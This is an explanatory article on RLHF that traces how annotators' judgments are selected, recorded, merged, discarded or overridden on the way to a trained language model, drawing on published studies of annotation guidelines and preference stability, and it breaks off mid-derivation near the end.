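# How Much Human Judgment Survives Between Annotators and a Trained Language Model

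## What is supposed to pass from annotators to the trained model?

A large language model first learns to predict text, and without further training it reproduces the patterns in that text, including false and abusive ones. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) describes reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) as the dominant technique for correcting this. Developers show annotators two answers to the same prompt and ask which is better. The developers train a second model to predict these choices, and then train the language model to write answers that the second model scores highly. Annotators, whom some papers call raters or labelers, are mostly contractors whom developers find through data companies.

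The method exists because people recognise good behaviour more easily than they can define it, as the survey *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) notes at the start. Annotators show what tact or good sense is through their choices, so nobody has to write a definition. But those choices are then often the only record of the annotators' judgment. If part of that judgment is lost on the way to the trained model, there may be no written description to check the model against.

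### Where the method came from

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) describes experiments with simulated robots and Atari games. Contractors read a one- or two-sentence description of a task, watched pairs of clips lasting a second or two, and picked the better clip, usually within five seconds. Half an hour to five hours of this was enough for most tasks, and about an hour taught a simulated robot to do a backflip. The standard tasks came with a true reward, which the researchers hid from the learning system and could later use to measure how much of the goal it had learned.

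Language tasks had no such check. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, applied the method to GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, and asked annotators to pick the best of four continuations or summaries. Five thousand choices were enough to make the model's prose reliably cheerful or vividly descriptive. But when the researchers made the same four-way choices themselves, they agreed with each other only about 60% of the time, where guessing would give 25%. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) used only comparisons between two summaries. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, then extended the method from single tasks to whatever customers typed into OpenAI's test interface. Annotators preferred the answers of their 1.3-billion-parameter model, InstructGPT,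 to those of GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger.

*The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, 2023) traces the optimisation methods back to control theory, where a goal such as using the least energy has a definite best solution and the reward for a given action doesn't change. The methods stayed much the same when they moved from robots to conversation, even though human preferences drift over time and differ between people.

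The training recipe has grown since InstructGPT, but its core sequence is still recognisable. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes 2026 models that go through many rounds of training, with separate stages for problems whose answers a program can check and, in some cases, a last stage that merges several specialist models into one. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats RLHF in production as a process in which developers keep revising the data, the safety policies and the reward models. Lambert notes that there is no public information on how much of the preference data behind the newest models comes from people and how much from other AI models.

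### The steps, and who sets them

| Step | What goes in | What comes out | Who decides the settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guidelines | The developer's aims | Written instructions and example judgments | Researchers, often with a data vendor |
| Comparison | A prompt and two answers, usually from the developer's own model | A preference label: this answer over that one | Researchers pick the prompts, the answers and the form; the annotator picks the winner |
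| Dataset | Labels from many annotators | A cleaned list of prompts with chosen and rejected answers | Researchers and vendor: whose labels to drop, whether to merge votes |
| Reward model | The dataset | A single score for any answer to any prompt | Researchers: the loss, the size of the model, its starting point |
| Policy training | Fresh prompts, the reward model, a reference model | The finished language model, or policy | Researchers: the penalty for drifting, the length of training |

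For InstructGPT, researchers wrote the instructions for about 40 contractors and settled edge cases with them in a shared chat room. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that the model therefore follows the researchers' preferences as well as the contractors'. For example, when asked what happens if a cannonball hits a pumpkin at high speed, InstructGPT replied that nobody could accurately predict it and listed the factors involved. The researchers suspected that this hedging came partly from their own instruction to reward epistemic humility. Coyne raises the separate question of whether annotators should stand in for the designers in this way or supply evidence or authority of their own.

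Suppose someone writes to an assistant, "I've had a headache for two days. What can I take?" A brief answer names a common painkiller and the dose. A cautious answer gives the same advice, then warns about mixing medicines and lists the symptoms that call for a doctor. Ten annotators compare the two, and seven choose the brief answer. Each choice makes one preference label, which shows only that the annotator preferred one answer to the other. Both might be good or both bad, and Lambert points out that a model can learn from the comparison either way.

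Ten labels is more than a pair usually gets. In the InstructGPT project, annotators ranked four to nine answers at a time, which yields 6 to 36 pairs per ranking, but to limit cost, most comparisons had only one annotator each.

The reward model turns these labels into scores. Write r(A) for the score of answer A. The usual assumption, the Bradley-Terry model, is that the chance of an annotator choosing A over B depends only on the difference between the scores:

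P(A over B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

If two options have equal scores, the annotator is equally likely to prefer either. As the gap widens, the chance that they prefer the higher-scoring one approaches 100%. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings is used to estimate who will win. They also built in a 10% chance that the annotator answers at random, however wide the gap, because they thought the formula alone overestimated how reliable people are.

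Training looks for the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give the standard form of the loss, the quantity that training makes as small as possible. For each label it is

loss = −ln σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

and training minimises the average over the dataset. In the headache example, let d be the score of the brief answer minus the score of the cautious one. Seven labels contribute −ln σ(d) each and three contribute −ln σ(−d). With d = 0 the average loss is 0.693. With d = 2 it is 0.727, because the three dissenting labels now count heavily against so wide a gap. The minimum, 0.611, lies where σ(d) = 0.7, and so

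d = ln(0.7 / 0.3) = ln(7/3) ≈ 0.85

If seven of ten annotators prefer a brief answer and three prefer a cautious one, the reward model fits their labels best when it scores the brief answer 0.85 higher, which is the log odds of the vote. The three minority labels keep the gap from being larger, as long as they stay in the dataset. Scores of 0.85 and 0 fit the labels exactly as well as 5.85 and 5, so these labels can't establish whether either answer is good in itself. It is also impossible to tell from the gap whether seven people firmly preferred brevity and three firmly preferred caution, or whether all ten were wavering.

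The figure also assumes that training can set each answer's score freely, an idealisation Halpern and colleagues also use. A real reward model is one network that scores every answer to every prompt, and it may miss 0.85 on any given pair. Ouyang and colleagues tested theirs by splitting their annotators into five groups. The reward models predicted 72.4% of the choices of annotators whose labels they had trained on, and 69.6% of the choices of annotators left out. Both results are respectable, since two annotators agreed with each other only about 73% of the time.

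After that the people leave. OpenAI trained InstructGPT's policy on about 31,000 prompts that carried no human labels at all, with the reward model's score in place of an annotator. The policy is the language model regarded as a probability distribution π over answers y to a prompt x, and the usual objective is to maximise

average of r(x, y) − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The average runs over prompts and over the policy's own answers. Here π_ref is the reference model, normally the model as it stood before this stage, after it had learned from example answers. The KL divergence measures how far the policy has moved from it: the average, over the policy's answers, of ln(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)). The designer's setting β, the KL coefficient, fixes the price of moving. A larger β holds the policy closer to where it began. (Some papers, Halpern and colleagues' among them, write β for the reciprocal, so that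 a larger β means the opposite.)

Ziegler and colleagues set β at 0.1 for summaries of news articles and 0.03 for summaries of Reddit posts. One reason for the penalty was that a reward model is reliable only for answers resembling those that annotators compared, and an unconstrained policy will produce answers unlike them. In the style experiments, the annotators judged style, and the researchers also relied on the penalty to keep the policy close enough to the reference model that its text stayed coherent and on topic. When they removed the penalty and trained for positive sentiment, the policy produced strings like "easily easily easily!" The objective has an exact solution, in which the policy multiplies each of the reference model's probabilities by a factor that grows with the reward.

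Direct preference optimization (DPO) rearranges that solution to express the reward of an answer, up to a constant that cancels in any comparison, as β times the logarithm of its probability under the policy divided by its probability under the reference model. Substituting this expression into the Bradley-Terry loss lets developers train the policy directly on the preference labels, without a separate reward model. This removes one source of error, the reward model's inaccurate scores for answers unlike any in the dataset. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (Raheja and Pochhi, 2026) points out that the other source of error remains, because DPO still reduces comparisons between answers to one score per answer.

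A simpler method, best-of-n, leaves the language model unchanged. The developer draws n answers from the reference model and keeps the one that the reward model scores highest (Sriraman and Block, 2026, *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*). Developers also use this filter to select training examples, and Lambert lists Meta's Llama 2 chat models and an early Anthropic assistant among the systems trained on examples selected this way.

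### Three ways a judgment can fail to arrive

An annotator's judgment can be lost because nobody recorded it, because somebody recorded it and then discarded it, or because something else later overrode it. The remedy depends on which of these happened. If nobody recorded the judgment, the developer has to ask annotators a different question. If somebody discarded it, the developer may only need to go back to the files. If something overrode it, better data may not help.

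A preference label doesn't record why an annotator chose an answer or how strongly they preferred it. One of the three people who chose the cautious headache answer may have thought the brief one dangerous, and another may have liked its tone a little better, but their labels are identical. If only one of the ten had judged the pair, as was usual for InstructGPT, the dataset would not show any disagreement. Annotators may also answer an easier question than the one the researchers intended. Ziegler and colleagues told annotators to penalise inaccurate summaries and did not mention copying. The resulting model copied whole sentences 71% of the time on Reddit posts and 98% of the time on news articles, and annotators preferred its summaries to human-written ones for 96% of the posts and 84% of the articles. The researchers concluded that annotators were probably checking for copying, which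 is quick. If so, the labels recorded the results of that check quite faithfully, but not what the same people would have thought after reading carefully.

Developers discard some of the information annotators provide, mostly as a matter of routine. Christiano and colleagues split the label evenly when an annotator judged two clips equally good, but left the pair out of the database when the annotator said the clips could not be compared. Ziegler and colleagues' vendor removed workers who did badly on test questions, along with their data. That may well have improved the labels, though on a matter of taste a careless worker and a dissenting one can look alike. Anthropic's early annotators marked their preference on an eight-point scale, which the researchers reduced to a choice between two answers. Lambert expects buyers to throw out a good part of the first batches from any new vendor. Halpern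 and colleagues report that many developers also take a majority vote before fitting the reward model. In the headache case, that would turn a seven-to-three split into a single label for the brief answer.

A judgment is overridden when it reaches the dataset intact but the trained model does something else. The reference model can cause this if it gives the favoured answer such a low probability that a modest reward cannot make up for it. Extra terms in the objective can also cause it. The final InstructGPT models were rewarded for predicting ordinary internet text, which the researchers added to repair losses on standard language tests and which did not depend on the annotators' judgments. In Ziegler and colleagues' work on cheerful prose, the cause was a coding error that flipped the signs of both the reward and the penalty, so the text stayed fluent while the model pursued what annotators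 had rated worst. The instructions had told annotators to treat sexually explicit continuations as strongly negative, and the model soon wrote only those, whatever the opening. The researchers were asleep and found out only when the training run had finished.

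## How much is decided before an annotator chooses?

Whether a discarded label is a loss depends on what the developer wanted from the annotator. Coyne distinguishes three models. Under the extension model, annotators apply the designers' views to cases the designers have no time to judge, so a designer who disagrees with an annotator can overrule them. Under the evidence model, annotators know something the designers don't. This may be a fact, such as whether a dose is safe, or what a community thinks, such as whether a word is offensive. Under the authority model, the annotators' choices are to some degree binding because of who the annotators are, whether or not the choices are right.

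Coyne doesn't think a lone contractor has this kind of authority. A group might, if it is a random or representative sample of the public and the developer has agreed to follow its decisions. One objection is that annotators answer to the company that hires them and writes their questions. Coyne replies that governments also create agencies and then let them decide independently. That shows such an arrangement is possible, but an ordinary annotation contract doesn't create one, because the developer may drop any worker or label.

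In the headache comparison, suppose the researchers prefer the brief answer and remove the three annotators who chose the cautious one. Under the extension model this is a success, because the remaining labels match the researchers' judgment better. If the labels are evidence about medicine, whether the removal helps depends on what the three knew. If one was a pharmacist, the researchers may have thrown away the best label of the ten. If the labels are evidence about public taste, the researchers now wrongly believe that everyone prefers brevity. Under the authority model, three people have lost a vote they had as much right to as the other seven. The reward model changes in every case, because the three dissenting labels were keeping the gap between the two answers' scores at 0.85.

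Developers often test annotators on gold-standard pairs, which the designers have already labelled, or measure how often annotators agree with each other. Coyne argues that both checks suit some purposes but work against others.

| What annotators supply | Whom to select | How to check the labels | How to merge them |
|---|---|---|---|
| The designers' judgment (extension) | People likely to choose as the designers would | Gold-standard pairs, or agreement among annotators | One verdict per pair is usually enough |
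| Evidence about facts | People with relevant expertise | Agreement among annotators | One verdict per pair is usually enough |
| Evidence about a community's views | A representative sample, or people who know the community well | Neither check | Keep the share who chose each answer |
| Authority | A random, representative sample | Neither check | A question of fairness, with majority rule as a starting point |

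How votes are merged depends on what a split vote means. When the question has a factual answer, taking the majority works well. If eleven annotators judge independently and each is right 70% of the time, the majority is right about 92% of the time. When the aim is to learn what a community thinks, a seven-to-three split is the result to report.

Coyne classes InstructGPT, with its researcher-written instructions, under extension. He classes the project behind HH-RLHF, Anthropic's public 2022 dataset of about 160,000 human choices, under evidence. Anthropic let its workers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves, picked them mainly for the sophistication and variety of their conversations, and banned only a few for very poor work. Authority is rarer, and Coyne's example is jury learning, a 2022 system from Gordon and colleagues that models each annotator separately. Even there,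 whoever runs the system picks the jury by deciding which groups count and in what proportion.

### One standard or many views

Written instructions largely determine which of these roles annotators can play. In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) call annotation prescriptive when the guidelines set out one belief for everyone to apply, and descriptive when they invite the annotator's own view. To show the difference, they gave the same 200 Twitter posts to three groups of 20 people, who marked each post as hateful or not. The first group answered whether they personally felt the post was hateful. The second had detailed guidelines and answered whether the post met the criteria for hate speech. The third answered the same question as the second but had only a short definition.

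Pairs within the first group agreed 73.9% of the time on average, compared with 93.7% in the second and 72.5% in the third. The two lower figures are not far above chance, because one label made up most of the answers and people answering at random in the same proportions would have agreed about two-thirds of the time. On Fleiss' kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the groups scored 0.20, 0.78 and 0.15.

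The third group's question sounded objective, but its members agreed no more than people who gave their personal opinion, and there was no systematic difference in which posts divided each group. With only a brief definition, people evidently still used their own views. The detailed guidelines did produce agreement in the second group, but that is no reason to think its members had come to see hate speech the same way. Their views may have differed as much as the first group's, and the dataset would not show it. This was one experiment on one contentious subject, and detailed guidelines may well increase agreement less when annotators compare two answers about headaches.

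Röttger and colleagues estimate that capturing a representative range of views on a single item through descriptive annotation takes dozens of annotators, if not hundreds, and they cite a project that recruited 641 people to judge 15 texts. Descriptive annotation also leaves the developer unable to tell a real difference of opinion from a mistake. Prescriptive annotation needs somebody to write the guidelines, and no guidelines cover everything, so annotators use their own judgment in the gaps. *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) points out that annotators usually don't record which guideline they applied, so nobody can later tell whether a label came from a guideline or from the annotator's own judgment. The paper proposes storing the guideline alongside the label.

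### What real guidelines contain

OpenAI told its contractors to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness when they labelled the training data for InstructGPT. For the final evaluations, it told them to put truthfulness and harmlessness first, which Ouyang and colleagues describe as what they really cared about. Teaching the model when to refuse was harder, and the researchers left it for future work.

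The published instructions are for evaluation, and they include an exception. Annotators should still favour the more helpful answer if it is much more helpful, only slightly less truthful or harmless, and not about a high-stakes matter such as medical advice. So an annotator who found the brief headache answer far more useful, but slightly less safe because it lacked warnings, would have to choose the cautious one. When labelling training data, the same person with the same opinion would have chosen the brief one. A training label in favour of the brief answer could therefore come from someone who thought it was riskier.

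Coyne complains that instructions to reward "helpful, truthful, and harmless" answers leave annotators unsure whether to use the company's understanding of those words, the community's or their own. The contractors don't seem to have felt unsure, since all 19 who answered OpenAI's survey agreed that the instructions made clear what they were supposed to do. But annotators on the project still disagreed on many comparisons, so either the comparisons were close or people were confidently applying different standards.

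Worked examples narrow this freedom more than general principles do. In February 2025 Business Insider's *Inside Grok's war on woke* described the training document that Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, gave to the annotators of its chatbot Grok. The document listed ten principles, among them "be unbiased", and rated sample answers as either a shining example or a violation. One sample answer said that it is possible to be racist against white people, then added that racism is often systemic and may affect marginalised groups differently. The document rated this a violation because the "however" weakened what should have been "a hard yes". Another answer listed the US government's measures at the border, and was rated a violation for failing to give critics of the government equal weight. An annotator could not have worked out from the word "unbiased" that the first answer should fail for adding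 a second perspective and the other for omitting one, so the examples largely determined the verdicts. Four workers told Business Insider that the training seemed to favour right-wing beliefs heavily, while another, who had worked elsewhere in the industry, called it "very normal work".

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains the company's own published standard, the Model Spec. The Spec separates hard rules, which no user or developer can override, from defaults, which they can change. It also pairs examples of compliant and violating answers. When a user asks for a business plan for a tobacco company, the compliant answer supplies one, and the violating answer first raises ethical questions about the business. Anyone at OpenAI can propose changes, dozens of staff have written parts of the text, and people from several departments approve the final version. According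 to RTInsights' *OpenAI's New Guidelines for Reinforcement Learning and Fine-tuning*, OpenAI intended researchers and data labelers to use the first version, released in 2024, as guidelines for RLHF. But the Spec describes the behaviour OpenAI wants, not how it trains its models, so readers can't tell from it how closely any particular label followed the guidelines.

The developer doesn't always write the rules annotators follow. Business Insider's *Here’s the list of websites gig workers used to fine-tune Anthropic’s AI* reports on a spreadsheet in which Surge AI, a data vendor, told workers on Anthropic's models which websites to use. Bloomberg and the *New England Journal of Medicine* were acceptable, while *The New York Times* and Reddit were not. Anthropic said the vendor made the list without its involvement. If so, the workers were applying the vendor's judgment about sources rather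 than Anthropic's. Governments may also add rules. A Chinese draft standard, CNCERT/CC's *Cybersecurity Technology*, sets safety requirements for annotation rules, annotators and the checking of their work.

### Prompts, answers and scales

Even without guidelines, annotators can judge only what they are shown. About four-fifths of the prompts behind InstructGPT's reward model came from customers trying out OpenAI's models, and annotators wrote the rest. For most of the project, those customers came from a waiting list that began with OpenAI employees, which biased the list towards the company's own networks. At least 96% of the data was in English. Only about 1% of the reward model's training prompts asked for a moral judgment and about 8% for opinionated content, so few labels covered the questions where people's values differ most. Ouyang and colleagues also told annotators to skip prompts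 whose purpose was very unclear, and annotators could not see the setting in which a customer would use the answer.

The answers came mostly from models that had already learned to imitate examples written by the annotators. An annotator ranks what these models produce and can't ask for something else. Perhaps the best reply to the person with the headache is to ask what they have already taken. If neither answer does that, the annotator can't express a preference for it in the comparison.

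The form of the question also affects which judgments reach the reward model. InstructGPT's annotators gave each answer a mark from 1 to 7, ticked boxes for problems such as harmful advice, and then ranked all the answers. The reward model learned from the ranking. The interface encouraged ties between answers of similar quality, but the researchers dropped tied pairs before training. Counting a tie as half a vote for each answer would have pushed the reward model to score the two answers more similarly. Dropping the pair means that the annotator's judgment that neither answer is better has no influence on the difference between their scores. Forcing annotators to choose keeps the pair in the data but may record an arbitrary choice as a preference.

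Researchers sometimes drop a question altogether. Early in their project, Ouyang and colleagues asked annotators whether an answer was "potentially harmful". They stopped because the question took too much speculation about how people would use the text, and switched to narrower ones, such as whether the answer contained violence or denigrated a protected group. Those are easier to answer consistently, but an annotator who foresees some other harm has fewer places to report it. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* lists interface design and fatigue among the things that shift people's judgments, and later experiments have measured how some of these choices affect the trained model.

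### Who gets to annotate

OpenAI found InstructGPT's contractors through Upwork, a freelancing site, and Scale AI, a data company. Candidates flagged sensitive text and ranked model answers, and the researchers compared these judgments with their own. The researchers also marked candidates' replies to delicate prompts and asked for which topics and cultural groups they felt able to recognise offensive speech. This last question was a substitute for hiring by demographic group, which the researchers could not legally do. They made the final choice subjectively, with soft cutoffs at 75% agreement on flagging and ranking and 6 out of 7 for the written replies.

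Developers often select annotators by how closely they agree with researchers. *A Survey of Large Language Models* (2023) describes projects that make the best-performing annotators "super raters", for example those who agree most with the researchers. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) reports that developers use agreement with experts to decide which annotators to keep. The 2023 survey also says that annotators should be well educated and have excellent English.

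A 75% cutoff is strict for questions of judgment. In OpenAI's earlier work on summaries, researchers agreed with each other only about 73% of the time, so on a task like that some of them might have failed a colleague's test. The score also doesn't show why a candidate fell short. One candidate might agree with the researchers on everything except health and safety, where she always picks the more cautious answer and they never do. If three in ten test pairs raise such an issue, she scores 70%. A careless candidate who guesses on six pairs in ten and agrees on the other four also scores about 70%. The cutoff rejects both, so along with the noise from careless guessing, it removes a consistent point of view before any labeling begins.

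The people who passed did not represent any particular population. Among the 19 who answered the demographic survey, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American. About three-quarters were under 35, and nearly nine in ten had a university degree.

Ouyang and colleagues also hired annotators from the same vendors without a screening test and kept their labels out of the training data. These annotators agreed with each other 77% of the time, compared with 73% for the screened annotators, and both groups preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 at about the same rate. So selecting people for agreement with the researchers did not produce a team that agreed more among themselves. The similar preference rates don't show that screening had no effect, because GPT-3 was so much worse at following instructions that even people with quite different values would probably have preferred InstructGPT.

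Coyne thinks OpenAI's screening had conflicting aims, since OpenAI wanted people who could recognise what offends different groups but also wanted people who agreed with OpenAI. His own framework offers a possible defence, which is that designers may themselves want the model to respect what various groups find offensive, and so hire people who can detect it. But then agreement with the researchers' own labels is a poor test, because the candidates worth hiring notice things the researchers miss.

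### Should the guidelines be strict?

The best argument for detailed rules is that "be helpful and safe" doesn't settle any question people disagree about. OpenAI argues that greater intelligence won't fix this, because intelligence alone can't determine which values to trade off against which. Written rules also let people tell whether a surprising answer is a mistake or the result of a policy. And no developer would want certain rules, such as a ban on helping to build a bomb, to depend on which contractor is on shift. Coyne adds that under the extension model the company remains responsible. He worries about developers who present a model as the product of the crowd's judgment while keeping most of the control, and so appear to pass on the blame for any harm.

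In August 2025 Reuters obtained Meta's internal standards for its chatbots, more than 200 pages defining what staff and contractors should treat as acceptable when building and training them. According to Global News' *Meta AI rules let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids, report shows*, the standards permitted romantic or sensual conversations with children. Because the rule was written down, reporters could quote it and Meta could not dismiss it as a stray output. Meta called the passages erroneous and removed them, and Senator Markey's office (2025) sent the company questions about how it had produced, approved and used the document.

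However, Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff, including its chief ethicist, had approved the standards. A contractor who followed them would have accepted replies that most adults would immediately reject, and a gold-standard check based on them would have counted a contractor's objection as an error. Strict guidelines also make annotators repeat the designers' mistakes consistently, and they remove the independent judgment that might have exposed those mistakes. Outsiders learned of the rule only because reporters obtained an internal document. Accountability is an argument for publishing guidelines, and a company can have strict guidelines without publishing them.

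Developers can also ask the public what the rules should be. For *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI surveyed more than 1,000 people worldwide, found that they largely agreed with the Model Spec, and changed some of the parts where they disagreed. In Coyne's terms, the survey is evidence about public opinion, since OpenAI still decided what to adopt. OpenAI has also released CoVal, a dataset of participants' rankings and the criteria derived from them. It presents these as the participants' views, not its own, and warns that different prompts, populations or ways of merging the answers would have produced different criteria.

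Coyne thinks who decides should depend on the question. He would leave tone and style to the designers, settle medical dosages by evidence, consult the community about offensiveness, and seek something closer to a democratic decision on whether a model should take sides in political controversies. The headache comparison combines at least two of these questions in one choice, because an annotator who chooses the brief answer is judging its medical content together with its tone and style. Coyne would collect such judgments separately, at greater cost, but he concedes that somebody must still decide how much each counts when they conflict.

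## Do the labels record judgments that annotators actually hold?

An annotator can apply a company's guidelines without agreeing with them. If the guidelines favour the cautious headache answer, she can mark it as better even if she finds it fussy, and her label is still a good one under Coyne's extension model. Whether she holds the judgment matters much more if the developer treats labels as votes or as evidence of what people think. Survey researchers have known for decades that people often answer questions even when they have no opinion.

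### Opinions that appear when someone asks

In 1947 the market researcher Sam Gill asked Americans about the fictitious Metallic Metals Act and offered them four opinions to choose from. 70% chose one. Converse (1964), in *The nature of belief systems in mass publics*, found a similar problem with real political issues. Interviewers had asked the same Americans the same questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960, and on several issues a person's answer in one year poorly predicted their answer in the next interview. Converse concluded that many people had no attitude on these issues and picked an answer more or less at random to oblige the interviewer. Researchers call such answers non-attitudes.

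The same thing can happen in annotation. Suppose a user writes "thanks", and an annotator is comparing two replies, "You're welcome!" and "Happy to help!" She may have no preference, but the form requires her to pick one.

People can also have real reasons for a choice without having a settled preference. Slovic (1995) argues in *The construction of preference* that people often form a preference only when asked for it, so equivalent ways of asking can produce different orderings. For example, people may choose one option but rate the other higher. In the headache comparison, an annotator who has just read several answers about overdoses may notice that the brief answer has no warnings and choose the cautious one. After an hour of long-winded answers, she may choose the brief one. She cares about both safety and brevity, but which matters more to her depends on what she has just read.

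A constructed preference may be a temporary departure from something more stable. In experiments by Simon (2008), people's preferences changed as they made a decision, then returned to baseline within a week in one experiment and within 15 minutes in another.

Annotators may also hold firm views but read the question differently. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, give the example of "helpful", which one annotator may take to mean informative, another emotionally supportive, and a third practical. Two annotators could want the same things from an assistant and still choose different headache answers because they disagree about which of those things "helpful" covers. The developer would have to rewrite the instructions to fix this, since more labels wouldn't help.

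### Rating the same thing twice

Most preference datasets can't show how common these problems are, because the same person rarely judges the same item twice. Ghafouri and colleagues chose two datasets that contain repeats or near-repeats. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) had 1,500 people from 75 countries talk with 21 language models and score the answers on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The software stored each score as a number from 1 to 100 but didn't show it to the participants, who had no guidelines on what made an answer good. For *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) asked 100 people to rate how harmful 150 prompts were, from 0 to 100.

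Ghafouri and colleagues used software to find pairs of very similar items that the same person had rated, and counted a pair as inconsistent if the two ratings differed by at least 15 points. In PRISM, 136 of 683 pairs (20%) were inconsistent, as were 240 of 673 (36%) in PluriHarms.

Both figures include people who did nothing inconsistent. In PRISM, 135 of the 136 pairs had identical prompts, but only 65 also had identical answers, and different answers may well deserve different scores. The 673 PluriHarms pairs come from just seven pairs of prompts, each rated by up to 100 people. To build the dataset, Li and colleagues had a language model write versions of the same request ranging from harmless to dangerous, so similar prompts often differ in harmfulness on purpose. Ghafouri and colleagues themselves expected people to rate one prompt as worse in four of the seven pairs. Their detailed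 results allow a rough breakdown of the 240 gaps:

| What the annotator did | Approximate number |
|---|---|
| Rated the worse prompt higher, as the researchers expected | 106 |
| Gave clearly different ratings to prompts the researchers considered equivalent | 82 |
| Rated the worse prompt lower | 31 |
| Gave ratings exactly 15 points apart, apparently | 21 |

The largest group is people who noticed the difference that Li and colleagues built in. Ghafouri and colleagues found 78 inconsistencies, or 12%, on a stricter count that requires a gap of more than 30 points between equivalent prompts or more than 15 points in the wrong direction.

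They also report that the median PRISM annotator gave conflicting scores on 56% of similar pairs, which is hard to reconcile with a rate of 20% across the 683 pairs. In a robustness check, they find a rate of 55% among nearly 44,000 PRISM pairs, but a pool that large probably consists mainly of different answers to the same prompt. Kirk and colleagues showed participants up to four answers to each opening prompt so that participants could score some higher than others.

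The best evidence of instability in PRISM comes from 44 cases in which the same person gave scores 15 to 90 points apart to identical answers from the same model to the same prompt. Ghafouri and colleagues classified 25 of these as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences and 4 as signs that the annotator had misread the answer or misunderstood the task. They judged the remaining case to be a real view that had not yet settled. One person scored the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. Another gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second.

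This classification depends heavily on what the researchers think people could plausibly care about. They classified all 18 cases of greetings and pleasantries as non-attitudes because they could not think of a preference that would explain the scores. But the annotator may have moved the slider carelessly, or scored the greeting lower because a better one appeared beside it. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that they can't observe what annotators were thinking. They are most concerned about questions of value, but only four of the 44 cases involved contested values, and they classified none of those four as a non-attitude. People probably repeat "Hello" more often than they repeat a moral question, so a search for accidental repeats will find more small talk than moral questions.

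### Do inconsistent annotators change the verdict?

Ghafouri and colleagues also report that, for 18.6% of PluriHarms prompts, removing highly inconsistent annotators flipped the majority verdict on whether the prompt was harmful. If so, unstable judgments could affect what a model learns to refuse. But inconsistency here was measured across different prompts on the same theme, such as self-harm, because nobody rated the same prompt twice. The researchers divided the variation in each person's ratings within a theme by the variation they would expect in a random selection of that person's ratings.

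This measure can penalise careful reading. Suppose one annotator gives 90 to every prompt that mentions self-harm, while another gives 10 to a prompt from someone seeking help and 90 to a request for methods. The second will usually score as less consistent, although she has paid more attention to what each prompt asks. The more consistent half of the annotators rated prompts about 13 points more harmful on average. Ghafouri and colleagues take this as a sign that unstable judgments tend to be permissive, but it could also mean that people who judge by topic are stricter than people who judge each request separately.

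The number of flips is uncertain too. Li and colleagues repeatedly drew five annotators per prompt and called the prompt harmful if most of the five rated it above 50. Drawing only from the more consistent half flipped 17 of the 150 verdicts (11%) compared with drawing from everyone, and drawing only from the less consistent half flipped 11. The total is 28, or 18.7%, so the published figure may combine the two. They had also deliberately chosen mostly borderline prompts, where changing one or two annotators can easily reverse the majority.

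### Swapping the answer after the choice

*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) directly tested whether people know which answer they chose. Fifty people each compared 20 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF. After some choices, a new page showed the selected answer and asked the person to justify choosing it. On four of the 20 trials, the page instead showed the answer the person had rejected, under the heading "You selected this response as the better one."

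One experiment had 50 people choose between answers, then sometimes showed them the answer they had rejected as if they had chosen it. Participants objected to only 18 of the 200 swaps (9%), and 39 of the 50 people missed all four of their swaps. One participant had chosen an explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star. When the page showed her the other answer, which wrongly described Lucifer as a planet, she praised it for being specific and accurate. Psychologists call this choice blindness, and in the original experiments people mostly failed to notice when researchers swapped photographs of faces they had chosen between.

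Wu presents the result as a challenge to the assumption that annotators have stable preferences. But the software recorded each choice before it swapped the answers, so failing to notice the swap can't have affected the original label. A person can compare two short texts sensibly and forget the details seconds later, particularly when she can no longer see the rejected one. She may also notice that something is wrong and say nothing. Nine participants who had not objected to any swap described the manipulation in a questionnaire afterwards. Wu counted a swap as detected only when the participant explicitly said that the answer was not the one they had chosen, so a complaint about the answer's quality didn't count.

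The written justifications suggest that many of the original choices had reasons behind them. In 69 of the 200 cases, the justification matched the person's original answer, even though the page showed the other one. In 42 cases it matched the swapped answer, in 71 it was too vague to tell, and in the remaining 18 the person detected the swap. If those 18 count as memory of the original, then 87 of the 129 informative responses, or about two-thirds, favored the original answer. Language models did most of this sorting, with some manual checking, so the exact split is less certain than the number of objections.

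The experiment casts more doubt on a common form of quality control, asking annotators to explain their choices. People can write a plausible defence of an answer they rejected, so a good explanation doesn't show that the label reflects a considered preference. Testing whether the original choices were stable would require showing participants the same pairs again, which Wu leaves for future work.

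### Can an unstable choice still be useful?

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) showed some participants the same pairs of answers twice. Participants compared answers to questions they had previously asked ChatGPT, and ten of them repeated 75 comparisons three days later without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer 68% of the time. When they had first called an answer "much better", they chose it again 74% of the time, compared with 59% when they had called it "slightly better". The difference could be chance in so small a sample, but it fits the idea that clear differences in quality produce more stable choices. The researchers then tested their reward model only on the "much better" labels.

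A defender of RLHF can reply that the usual mathematics never required people to choose the same answer every time. The Bradley-Terry model belongs to a family called random-utility models, in which a person values one answer more but only chooses it with some probability. Suppose that probability is p on each occasion. The chance of choosing the same answer twice is then

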